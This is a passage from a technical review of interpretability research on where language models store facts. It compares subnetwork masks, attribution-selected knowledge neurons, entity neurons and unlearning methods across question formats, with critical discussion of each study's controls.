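The development set could also serve as the comparison, because the mask did not target its questions either. Using it in place of the unlinked questions gives −10.0 points for head tuning, −1.1 for LoRA and −4.2 for full fine-tuning. However, researchers normally use a development set to choose training settings, which may inflate its scores. The effect under head tuning is large with either comparison. The effects under LoRA and full fine-tuning each change by more than a point between the two comparisons, and their order reverses.

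### Splitting the linked questions in half

Bayazit and colleagues ran a better control for specificity. They randomly divided the linked questions into two halves with no facts in common, trained a separate mask for each half, and tested each mask on both. This matched-fact control applies the same intervention to other facts of the same kind. Answer length does not confound the comparison because every question has a one-token answer.

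Averaged over the three tuning methods and both masks, the change in accuracy from the intact model was 3.6 points worse on a mask's own half than on the other half. Individual results vary a lot.

| Tuning | Mask trained on | Own half: learned mask | Own half: random mask | Other half: learned mask | Other half: random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | half 1 | −15.11 | −1.75 | −6.95 | −8.00 |
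| | half 2 | −9.93 | −6.22 | −7.28 | −2.30 |
| LoRA | half 1 | −2.95 | −0.93 | −2.02 | −2.75 |
| | half 2 | −4.39 | −2.57 | −3.14 | −0.93 |
| Full fine-tuning | half 1 | −5.33 | −2.94 | +4.39 | +2.19 |
| | half 2 | +0.36 | +3.11 | −0.92 | −1.65 |

In all six rows, the learned mask harms its own half more than a random mask of the same size does. The extra harm is 13.4 points for the first half under head tuning and 1.8 to 3.7 points in the other rows.

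The evidence that this harm is limited to the target facts is less consistent. Under head tuning, the mask for half 1 behaves as a specific mask should, badly reducing performance on half 1 and harming half 2 slightly less than random removal does. But the mask for half 2 lowers performance on half 1 by about 5.0 points more than random removal does, and on half 2 by only 3.7 points more. The two halves share no facts but may share concepts, so the mask for half 2 may be blocking something broader than individual facts.

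Bayazit and colleagues take the control as a sign that the drop is specific to the removed knowledge under head tuning and LoRA. For LoRA, the differences between a mask's own half and the other half are only 0.9 and 1.3 points, smaller than the 3.7-point standard error of one accuracy on about 180 questions. Under full fine-tuning, the difference for the half 1 mask is larger, at 9.7 points, but a random mask of the same size produced a 5.1-point difference between the same two halves. For the half 2 mask, accuracy relative to the intact model was 1.3 points better on the mask's own half than on the other half.

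### The neuron mask

Removing whole neurons had a moderate effect under head tuning, lowering accuracy by 6.61 points on the linked questions and about 3.2 on the unlinked ones. After LoRA or full fine-tuning, the drop disappeared, and accuracy on the linked questions was slightly above the intact model's.

Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the knowledge either still transfers to the task or comes back during fine-tuning. They cite earlier work in which models relearned concepts after the neurons involved were removed. Either way, the removal would not be a lasting obstacle to answering. The effect under head tuning may instead have been mostly general damage that fine-tuning then repaired. The experiment has no random neuron mask to test this, because its random mask is matched to the weight mask in the number of weights removed.

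The neuron result also suggests that perplexity is a poor predictor of performance on a question task. In the earlier experiments on ConceptNet facts, neuron masks raised target perplexity about 35 times as much as weight masks did. On CommonsenseQA, they lowered performance less than weight masks did under all three tuning methods. The target sets differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but strong suppression on sentence completions does not guarantee a large drop on questions.

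### What the drop can and cannot establish

When the subnetwork was removed and the transformer's weights were frozen, a newly trained multiple-choice head did barely better than chance on the linked questions. Accuracy fell far more than when random weights were removed, and more than it did on the unlinked questions. This is reasonable evidence that the removed weights matter for more than the sentences used to find them. The evidence is much weaker for models that can adapt their weights after the removal. Bayazit and colleagues write in their conclusion that a model loses its ability to transfer the knowledge when fine-tuned. Elsewhere they limit the claim to parameter-efficient methods, here head tuning and LoRA, but their results support it well only for head tuning.

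The drop under head tuning does not show that the model has lost the facts, since removing a subnetwork that only controls access to them would have the same effect. The smaller drops after LoRA and full fine-tuning do not show whether the facts were lost either, because training may have restored access to them, enabled the model to reach them another way, or taught it some of them again.

The drop could also occur even if the fact is still present in some other form. Mask training pushed the model towards a uniform output on the target prompts, which may have distorted the final vector whenever the concepts in those prompts appear. The multiple-choice head was trained on questions that presumably mostly involved other facts, so it would not have been trained on these distorted vectors and could fail on the linked questions. The split-half control does not rule this out, since the distortion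 would also be worst for a mask's own facts.

The experiment also doesn't show that the intact model uses the removed weights to answer these questions. Each masked model learned the task after the removal, so it could not have learned to use those weights for it. A more direct test would fine-tune the intact model first, then remove the subnetwork and ask the questions without further training. If accuracy fell on the linked questions and the controls showed no similar drop, that would at least show that the fine-tuned model depended on those weights. Even then, the removal might have disrupted the process that normally produces the answers without removing any part of it.

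### Larger models and other questions

No one seems to have published a replication of this experiment on a larger model or another question set, though a minor one could easily go unnoticed. The result therefore rests on one small model from 2019, which got fewer than half of the linked questions right even before the removal.

The nearest thing to a test across many models has a different design. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, studied 20 open models using questions about 525 people, events and other subjects from Wikipedia. For each subject, they ran the model on ten questions about it and 50 questions about five unrelated subjects. They then looked for MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between the two sets of questions, and set those activations to zero in all but the first five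 layers. There was no fine-tuning after the removal. Their score for a model is

$$\frac{|\text{accuracy on unrelated questions} - \text{accuracy on the subject's questions}|}{\text{accuracy before the removal}}$$

with both accuracies in the numerator measured after the removal. The researchers averaged it over removals of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the neurons in each layer.

On multiple-choice questions, the score rose steadily with size in Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, from 0.019 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.184 at 14 billion. Given the accuracy of the intact models, these scores correspond to gaps of roughly 1 percentage point in the smallest model and 15 in the largest. Across all 20 models, the score correlated strongly with accuracy on the questions (*r* = 0.92). If the trend applies to other methods, GPT-2 small may be a poor place to look for subnetworks that affect only certain questions.

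However, these results do not replicate the CommonsenseQA finding. Hong and colleagues removed at least 10% of the neurons in the affected layers, a far larger share than the learned weight masks removed. They also used the same questions to choose the neurons and to run the test, so the gap may partly reflect the wording of those questions rather than knowledge of the subject. The score uses an absolute difference, so chance variation pushes it above zero and makes very small scores hard to interpret.

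Elhelo and colleagues come closer in method. They adapted the learned mask to models with 7 to 27 billion weights that already follow instructions, so they could remove components and then ask questions without fine-tuning that might repair the damage. They tested facts such as capitals and official languages instead of using CommonsenseQA, and asked about each fact in several formats.

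## The same fact asked in different formats

If a model stored each fact once, "What is the capital of France?" and "The capital of France is ___" would draw on the same stored fact, and a subnetwork that held it would matter for both. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by following facts through training to see whether a model that learns a fact in one format can also use it in others. They also trained a separate mask for each combination of a fact and a format.

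| Format | Example for (France, capital, Paris) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Continue "The capital city of France is" | generation |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Supply the missing word in a sentence | generation |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | generation |
| Multiple choice | Pick the capital from four cities | discrimination |
| Negative multiple choice | Pick the city that is not the capital from two | discrimination |
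| Verification | Judge "The capital city of France is Paris" true or false | discrimination |

### When a fact becomes usable in each format

The training study used OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers tested the 7B model at 105 checkpoints on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. Each fact had ten wordings per format. The score was the average probability of the correct answer's first token, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and certainty gives 1.

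A fact *f* emerges in a format *t* at the first checkpoint where its score exceeds 0.6. The format itself emerges at the first checkpoint where at least 25% of the facts pass that threshold. If all formats draw on one store, a fact that the model can already use in some other format should be usable in *t* as soon as the model can handle *t* at all. Elhelo and colleagues call this the co-emergence hypothesis:

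$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\ E(\cdot,t)\right)$$

Here *E*(*f*, *t*) is the training step at which the fact emerges in format *t*, *E*(*f*, t̄) is the earliest step at which it emerges in any other format, and *E*(·, *t*) is the step at which the format emerges. For example, multiple choice emerged after about 99,000 steps, so if the model could already complete the sentence about France by then, it should have been able to pick Paris from four cities at the same checkpoint.

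Six formats and 230 facts give 1,380 pairs. In 174 of them, the fact emerged first in the format under test, so transfer from another format could not be tested. The researchers also excluded 175 failures in which, by the deadline, the model could no longer use the format or no longer recalled the fact in other formats. The 7B model missed the deadline in 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs, and the 32B model missed it in 50.3% of 1,074 pairs. Changing the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 barely affected the 7B result, but the 32B rate fell to 33.5% at 0.8, where far fewer pairs were testable.

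Facts carried over better from generation formats than from discrimination formats. With verification excluded as a target format, 40–90% of facts that had emerged in a generation format also emerged in another format by the deadline, compared with 3–42% of facts that had emerged in a discrimination format.

A model with a single store could also miss many of these deadlines. For a fact it already knows elsewhere, the deadline is the moment the format emerges, which may require only a quarter of the facts to pass. If the model's skill at the format then improves gradually, many other facts will pass late. Formats also differ in how strongly a model has to know a fact. If a single store adds the same amount to the logit of "Paris" in two formats, and all the alternatives start at 0, "Paris" will get a lower probability in an open question with, say, 1,000 plausible cities than in a multiple-choice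 question with four options.

| Added by the store | P(Paris), multiple choice | P(Paris), open question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.75 |

A contribution of 4 is enough for the fact to pass the threshold in multiple choice but not in the open question. This would explain why facts carry over poorly from discrimination to generation. It does not explain failures in the opposite direction, though some of those could occur because the model learns the discrimination formats gradually.

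Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found something like partial knowledge in trained models. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, 52–60% of wrong answers to open questions were near misses, meaning the model picked the right answer in at least three of four orderings of a multiple-choice version. In a 1-billion-weight model the share was 6%, about what independent guesses would produce. In the near misses, the model's internal state during the open question was relatively close to its typical state for the right answer.

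Elhelo and colleagues also ran a statistical test. If fact and format act independently, the log-probability of the correct answer should be the sum of an effect of the fact and an effect of the format. Their model adds a term for the interaction between the two, written here as *C*:

$$\log P(\text{correct}) = M + A_{\text{fact}} + B_{\text{format}} + C_{\text{fact, format}} + \text{noise}$$

*M* is the overall average, and the noise is the variation between wordings. The interaction was significant at every checkpoint. In the final model, it explained 23% of the variance, while the fact explained 35% and the format 3%. This rules out the additive model, but the single store in the example doesn't fit that model either. Raising the store's contribution from 4 to 8 multiplies the probability in the open question by about 14 but hardly changes it in multiple choice.

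A model can also learn a format and a fact at different times. In OLMo-3-7B, verification was the last format to emerge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that, by contrast, these models could verify a fact before they could produce it. The models had already completed general training and could presumably judge statements from the start, so only the facts were new. The late emergence of verification in OLMo is therefore probably better evidence about the format than about where the model keeps its facts.

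### A separate mask for each format

The mask experiments test the idea of separate storage more directly because they examine the model's internals. Elhelo and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 (7B and 13B) and Gemma-2 (9B, and 27B for two relations). They dropped the completion format, which does not suit models trained for chat, and added two-step questions for some relations. They kept only facts that the model answered well in every format. For company headquarters and musicians' instruments, they trained masks on only a random subset of those facts to save computing time. In the three smaller models, this gave them masks for 17 to 51 facts per model and relation.

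Their masks select attention heads and MLP neurons instead of individual weights, and an entry of 0 marks a component for removal. The loss for one fact *f*\* in one format *t*\* is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

The necessity term pushes the masked model's probability of the correct answer towards chance:

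$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = \left(p(f^*, t^*, \theta \circ m) - \tau\right)^2$$

The chance level τ is 0 for generation formats, 0.25 for multiple choice and 0.5 for the two-option formats. For discrimination formats, an extra term moves the lost probability to the wrong options, so the mask succeeds only if it changes the model's choice, not if it leaves the model unable to choose.

The sufficiency term uses the placeholder test described earlier and rewards a return to the original probability.

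The specificity term penalises any change in the model's answers about the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. It applies to both interventions, so copying the activations should not restore those other answers either. The sparsity term limits the number of chosen components, with β set to 10.

The researchers trained the masks for a fact one at a time, in random order, and excluded from each mask any components that an earlier mask had used, so the resulting subnetworks could not overlap. They used five wordings for training and two for evaluation, and also held out a quarter of the other facts for evaluation.

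In OLMo-2-7B, removing a subnetwork for official languages lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89% of the original value, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the subnetwork's activations into the placeholder run restored 69–102% of the lost accuracy. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the targeted fact and format fell by 10–93%, while accuracy on the other combinations fell by at most 2%.

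The masks still shared few components without the rule against overlap, so the rule did not cause the separation. They also worked about as well without it. Their average overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components in the two masks combined, was 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for attention heads. For two masks of 1,000 neurons each, 0.05 means about 95 shared neurons. Random selections from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004, or about eight neurons, so the masks do have a small common core of neurons.

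A low overlap between formats is hard to interpret without a comparison within one format. In Bayazit and colleagues' experiments, masks trained for the same facts with different random seeds selected largely different weights. If two masks for France's capital in open questions also overlapped by only 0.05, the low overlap between formats would reflect how many different masks the search can find. Elhelo and colleagues leave the search for further subnetworks within one format to future work.

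Formats can share few components even without a training loss that separates them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared the most important 1% of units for sums in digits and sums in words in 13 models. The average overlap was 0.145 for English and about 0.07 for Spanish and Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English words were more accurate in English (*r* = 0.75). This correlation suggests that abilities carry over better between formats that share components, though arithmetic is a different ability from recall.

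A knowledge-critical subnetwork can therefore pass tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity and still govern a fact in only one format. Bayazit and colleagues trained their masks on sentences with a missing last word, so their perplexity results alone cannot rule this out. But their loss did not protect other formats, and the masks may well have affected shared parts of the model. The large drop on CommonsenseQA under head tuning suggests that they did.

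### Producing an answer and recognising one

Some of these subnetworks were easier to isolate than others. To compare them, Elhelo and colleagues defined an entanglement score, which averages three quantities:

$$\text{Ent}(f,t) = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1 - \Delta_{\text{target}}) + \bar{\Delta}_{\text{other facts}} + \bar{\Delta}_{\text{other formats}}\right]$$

The first Δ is the relative drop in accuracy on the targeted fact and format, and the other two are the average changes on other facts and in other formats. If accuracy falls by 80% on the target, 4% on other facts and 6% in other formats, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3, or 0.10. A removal scores 0 if accuracy falls by 100% on the target and doesn't change on other facts or in other formats.

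The average across 15 combinations of model and relation was 0.11 for generation formats and 0.21 for discrimination formats. Verification (0.25) and negative multiple choice (0.24) had the highest scores. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that the parameters behind discrimination formats are more entangled with those behind other formats and facts.

However, the score mixes collateral damage with failure to suppress the target. If accuracy falls by only 40% on the target and 2% elsewhere, the score is also 0.21, despite little collateral damage. Negative multiple choice typically showed the smallest drops on the target, so part of its high score comes from weak suppression. The researchers link the two because the specificity penalty can stop a mask from fully suppressing a target that shares components with other answers. That is plausible, but a format that asks the model to choose between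 answers may also be harder to disrupt because recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

The verification results need extra care because, when verification was the target, the researchers trained and scored the mask only on true statements. A mask could therefore succeed by making the model more likely to answer "False" to any statement about France's capital, without removing the fact.

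### Removing a subnetwork when the model can reason

A model that writes out its reasoning can restate a question in another form before answering. If different formats rely on different components, restating the question should help the model answer after a subnetwork is removed. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by reusing their masks and letting the models generate up to 200 tokens of reasoning before the answer. They left out the two-step questions.

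The figures below are for landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, and the other models and relations showed similar patterns.

| Subnetwork removed | Drop in accuracy, direct answer | Drop in accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The one for the format of the question | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| The one for another format, choosing the most damaging for each fact | at most 8% | 11–31% |

When Elhelo and colleagues removed the subnetwork for a question's own format, reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy. But removing subnetworks for other formats hurt accuracy more when the model reasoned than when it didn't. They take this as evidence that reasoning draws on components from several formats.

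The recovery shows that removing one of these subnetworks often leaves the fact in the model. The evidence that the model borrows from other formats' subnetworks is somewhat weaker. For each fact, the researchers counted only the most damaging removal of another format's subnetwork, which picks up chance errors as well as real dependence. A long reasoning text also gives a damaged model many more chances to go wrong than a one-word answer. Removing the same number of random components during reasoning would show how much of the 11–31% comes from general damage.

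### Whether the formats share a store

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models keep task-specific encodings of individual facts, instead of drawing on a store that all formats share. The masks show that format-specific subnetworks exist, but the loss used to train the masks was bound to favour such subnetworks. If France's capital were in a shared store, removing that store would damage the fact in every format, and the loss's specificity term would penalise that. The penalty would then steer the search towards parts of the model further downstream that matter for only one format.

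In the store-and-gate model from earlier, suppose one store adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" in every format, and a gate passes that contribution on for open questions about France's capital. Without the gate, the model can't answer the open question, but it can still answer the multiple-choice version and open questions about Germany. Copying the gate's output into a placeholder run restores "Paris", as in the earlier version. The gate therefore meets all the criteria, even though the fact is stored only once, in the store.

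One of the two objections the researchers answer is that a flexible search can find a suitable subset in any large network. They reply that they measured the effects on wordings and facts held out from training. This is good evidence against overfitting to particular prompts, but it doesn't rule out a real gate, which would pass the same test.

The other objection is that all formats draw on one shared store of facts, and each format has its own readout. The researchers reply that removing a readout should then damage every fact in that format, and removing a fact from the store should damage it in every format, but they observed neither. Because other facts were undamaged, a readout that treats all facts alike is ruled out. The evidence against a shared store is much weaker, because the training penalised any mask that damaged other formats. A better test would train a mask to suppress a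 fact in all formats while sparing other facts. If the mask also suppressed the fact in a format left out of its training, the formats would very likely share something.

They add that a readout specific to both a fact and a format already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction between storage and readout does not affect their conclusion. They are right that the distinction doesn't matter for predicting which answers a removal will change, but it does matter for deleting a fact, because a readout can encode when to let the answer "Paris" through without encoding the answer itself.

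They are more cautious in stating their limitations than in their conclusion. They studied well-known facts that fit a subject-relation-object pattern. They do not know how many subnetworks support a fact within one format. They also say a subnetwork that restores an answer need not encode the whole fact, since other parameters may contribute.

Other experiments suggest that different formats share at least some machinery. Yona and colleagues used fragments such as "The origin of Donald Trump" to locate neurons, then tested those neurons on questions about the same people and places. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the selected neuron selectively impaired recall for 131 of 200 entities, and 99% of the selected neurons were in the first six layers. These neurons give access to an entity rather than to one particular fact, and the effects were weaker in the other models tested, including an OLMo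 model. Rana found that open questions with the same answer lead to similar internal states, even when one is about a person and another is about a film. However, the states could converge after recall, so this result does not show where the fact is stored.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give the clearest example of a model storing a fact but failing to produce it in a particular format. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented capitals. One copy saw the facts only as statements, while the other saw them in five forms. Both then received identical training on new capitals, written only as statements. Afterwards, both could complete "The capital of X is" with over 99% accuracy. On the list form "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the copy first trained only on statements scored 0% and the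 other scored 97.7%.

In the statement-trained copy, the researchers then replaced the internal state just before the answer to the list prompt with the state from a statement prompt. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A state from a statement about a different country raised it to 95.1%, and one from a question about currency raised it to 94.6%. A random state of the same size did not improve accuracy. A state from another fact cannot supply the missing capital, so the model must have stored it already and lacked only a way to retrieve it in list form.

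This example differs from the subnetworks that Elhelo and colleagues found because the failure affected nearly every fact in the list form. The evidence also comes mainly from small models fine-tuned on artificial facts, and the forms differ far less than an open question and a true-or-false statement do. The example shows that a model can fail in one format even when the formats share a store of facts, but it doesn't show that the format-specific masks work this way.

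### Editing and unlearning in one format

The same problem affects attempts to change or delete a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that edits made with ROME, which rewrites a fact in an MLP layer, had inconsistent effects across different expressions of the same knowledge. More recent work has measured how far such changes carry over to other expressions.

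*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tests several methods of making two models forget 200 famous people. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) make texts about the person less probable. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the person, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The table shows the percentage drop in the probability of the correct answer for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The first figure in each cell is for the people to be forgotten and the second is for control questions. In the spelled-out format, the model must give its answer letter by letter.

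| Method | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 / 8.4 | 49.0 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 8.3 | 14.6 / 4.2 |
| NPO | 46.8 / 6.4 | 53.4 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 6.9 | 17.3 / 5.3 |
| Rejection tuning | 58.1 / 48.1 | 34.0 / 29.1 | 5.7 / 5.3 | 19.2 / 13.9 |
| DPO | 48.9 / 33.0 | 27.3 / 20.4 | 4.4 / 1.2 | 11.6 / 6.1 |
| Concept redirection | 71.5 / 3.5 | 59.6 / 7.8 | 24.5 / 3.1 | 28.7 / 1.8 |

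On open questions, rejection tuning lowered the probability of correct answers about unrelated subjects almost as much as about the targeted people, so it mostly taught the model to refuse open questions. It did almost nothing in multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO were more specific to the targeted people, but they too had much less effect in multiple choice and when the model had to spell out its answer.

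Guessing explains some of the gap in multiple choice. With four options, a model without the fact would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%, so the starting value of 71.5% could fall by at most 65% in relative terms. Guessing cannot explain the weak effect on spelled-out answers.

Ye and colleagues' own method, concept redirection, changes an MLP layer so that the model's representation of one person, such as Stephen King, becomes its representation of another, such as Donald Trump. On Llama3, this had the largest effect in all four formats and did little harm to the controls, which fits the idea that formats share an early step of identifying the subject. But the effect was uneven, and the method disrupts everything the model knows about a person rather than a single fact.

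Training a model on a new version of a fact can also leave the old version in place. After Davidson and colleagues taught their models an invented fact, they replaced the answer in all the training sentences and continued training. The models then produced only the new answer, but when asked to verify the two versions, they accepted both. The new training sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong, so the training did little to make the models reject it.

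An edit can even carry over to questions for which the new answer is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated versions of the query and found that they gave the new answer nearly as often as for the original query. This suggests that the edits had tied the answer to words in the prompt without changing what the model represents as true.

Unlearning results from 2026 are mixed. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), error rates were high on the questions used for unlearning but much lower on rephrased ones. Models showed more forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found that unlearning with text and images carried over better to text-only questions than text-only unlearning did to questions with images.

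By contrast, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that forgetting carried over almost completely to unseen rewordings of the questions in its multilingual benchmark, with gaps between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. Rewording a question changes it less than making it multiple-choice, which may partly explain why these results differ from Ye and colleagues'.

The scoring method can also change the result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) scored multiple-choice answers in two ways, by the most probable letter and by the option whose text was most probable. Further fine-tuning appeared to restore the unlearned model's original accuracy when the researchers scored letters, but not when they scored option text.

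## Ablating neurons and experts chosen by attribution, and the controls this needs

Elhelo and colleagues trained a separate mask for every combination of fact and format, which takes a lot of computing. A method that takes less is to score each component by its contribution to an answer, which researchers call attribution, and then ablate the few components with the highest scores. This needs no mask training, so it is practical for very large models, but it also has no loss term to protect other facts or formats. The evidence is therefore only as strong as the comparisons the experimenter makes afterwards.

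### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in the MLP neurons of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they asked how the probability of "Dublin" changes as one neuron's activation rises from 0 to its normal value:

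$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and *P* is the probability of the correct answer at a given activation. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much *P* responds to a tiny change in the activation. The method is called integrated gradients. In practice, the researchers averaged the gradient at 20 evenly spaced activations and multiplied the result by the normal activation. If the normal activation is 2 and the average gradient is 0.1, the neuron's score is 0.2. A single gradient at the normal activation could be misleading, because *P* may have levelled off by then even if the neuron raised it.

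Adding up a gradient along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. As written, the formula therefore reduces to

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$$

which is how much the probability falls if an experimenter zeroes that neuron alone. A high score is a prediction about zero ablation.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose attribution score was more than 20% of the highest. To filter out neurons that respond to the grammar or vocabulary of one sentence, they kept only those that recurred across most wordings of the same fact. They started with a cut-off of 70% of wordings and adjusted it for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 of these "knowledge neurons" if they had the same relation, but only 0.09 if they had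 different relations.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03% of its original value. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When the researchers selected neurons by how active they were instead of by their attribution scores, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

The method selects neurons whose removal should lower the probability, so the drop after zeroing is partly built in. The rise after doubling is better evidence, because the selection used no activations above the normal value. The comparison with highly active neurons rules out the possibility that zeroing any strongly active neuron has this effect, but it is not a random control, and the paper tests random neurons in only one experiment.

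In that experiment, the researchers tried to change facts by subtracting the vector for the old answer from each knowledge neuron's output vector and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons the same way. But editing a neuron's output vector has little effect on a prompt where that neuron is nearly inactive. The difference may show only that knowledge neurons are active on the prompt, not that they stored the old answer.

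Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across its facts. For places of birth, perplexity roughly doubled on the erased facts and rose by 1.1% on other relations. For work locations, it rose by 141.2% on the erased facts and 10.1% on other relations. Some of these neurons therefore seem to contribute to a relation more than to any single fact.

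### The same method applied to grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues asked whether the method would also find neurons for something that is not a fact. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "that" would be ungrammatical. They ran the search on 283 pairs, each a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", using 1,000 sentences per pair.

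The same neuron turned up for every pair with "these" or "those". Another turned up for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". The method localises grammatical number as neatly as it localises a fact such as the capital of Ireland. The neurons for grammar were also in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words that weren't used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that appears more often with plurals but can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron's effect seems to depend on which words tend to occur together rather than on a rule of grammar.

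Zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues point to similarly weak effects for facts, citing earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They also give an example in which GPT-2 XL, after being edited with ROME, recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

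They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their grammar result is strong evidence for a narrower point, that finding a few neurons with high attribution scores does not show that they store a fact. The broader conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Under the definition used here, a pattern that links "capital", "Ireland" and "Dublin" would count as a stored fact, even if it worked for only some wordings.

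The weak effects could also mean that a fact is spread over many neurons, or that the model stores it more than once. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) reported that different knowledge neurons can store the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2025) found the assumption that a fact sits in a few neurons too rigid, and criticised it for neglecting attention.

### Neurons that recur for every prompt

Balogh (2026) poses a more direct challenge in *Darkness Visible*, which applies integrated gradients to the last MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh took the 20 neurons with the highest attribution. If the neurons stored individual facts, the top 20 should differ between prompts about Paris and Jupiter. Instead, eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts.

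Balogh then zeroed each prompt's 20 neurons. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and" after attention has already supplied the factual answer. On this view, the neurons are "routing infrastructure" for facts that reach the layer from elsewhere.

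The rise in the answer's probability is hard to reconcile with the attribution formula. Zeroing a single neuron with a large positive score should lower the probability, and zeroing 20 such neurons together could raise it only if they interact strongly. A simpler explanation is that the ranking also included neurons with large negative scores, which lower the answer's probability. Balogh does not say how the ranking treated the sign of the scores. Dai and colleagues kept only neurons with large positive scores, so the two experiments may have removed different kinds of neurons.

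Balogh's study also differs in that it used no filter for wording and reports no comparison with a random set of 20 neurons. The filter would probably not have removed the recurring neurons, since a neuron that appears for every prompt also appears for every wording of one fact. The last layer is an unusual place to look, because it receives a nearly finished prediction. Balogh accepts that MLPs in middle layers can promote the right answer, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The very low overlap between unrelated facts in BERT suggests that recurrence was not a major problem there.

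The result still matters for anyone who uses attribution on a GPT-style model. A neuron's high score for "Paris" is weak evidence that the neuron is specific to that answer, unless the experimenter has also checked which neurons score highly for "Jupiter".

### Neurons for people and places

The entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B, which they call entity cells, avoid one weakness of knowledge neurons. The researchers did not select them by their effect on an answer. They took up to 100 short prompts about an entity and recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They standardised the activations using 399 unrelated prompts and scored each neuron by

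$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where *z* is the standardised activation. The score is high for a neuron that responds strongly and steadily to the name whatever the prompt asks about it. If suppressing that neuron then harms recall, the selection did not guarantee the result.

This happened for 131 of 200 entities, while recall of control entities stayed near normal, which rules out general damage. However, the multiplier of −3 moves an activation four times as far from its normal value as zeroing does. The evidence for each entity also comes from only two questions, so 131 is approximate.

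The top-ranked neuron mostly stayed the same when the researchers misspelled Barack Obama's name or wrote "Paris" in other languages. They take this as a sign that the neurons represent an entity's identity and not a particular string of letters. At least one pair on their list is awkward for this interpretation, because "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share a top neuron, and suppressing it passed the test for the city but not for the woman. The researchers measured activations at the end of each name, so the search seems to have found a neuron for the word "Troy".

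These results are compatible with Balogh's. An early neuron can help the model identify the person a question is about, and a neuron in the last layer can adjust an almost complete prediction, without either having to contain the fact itself.

### Switching off experts in larger models

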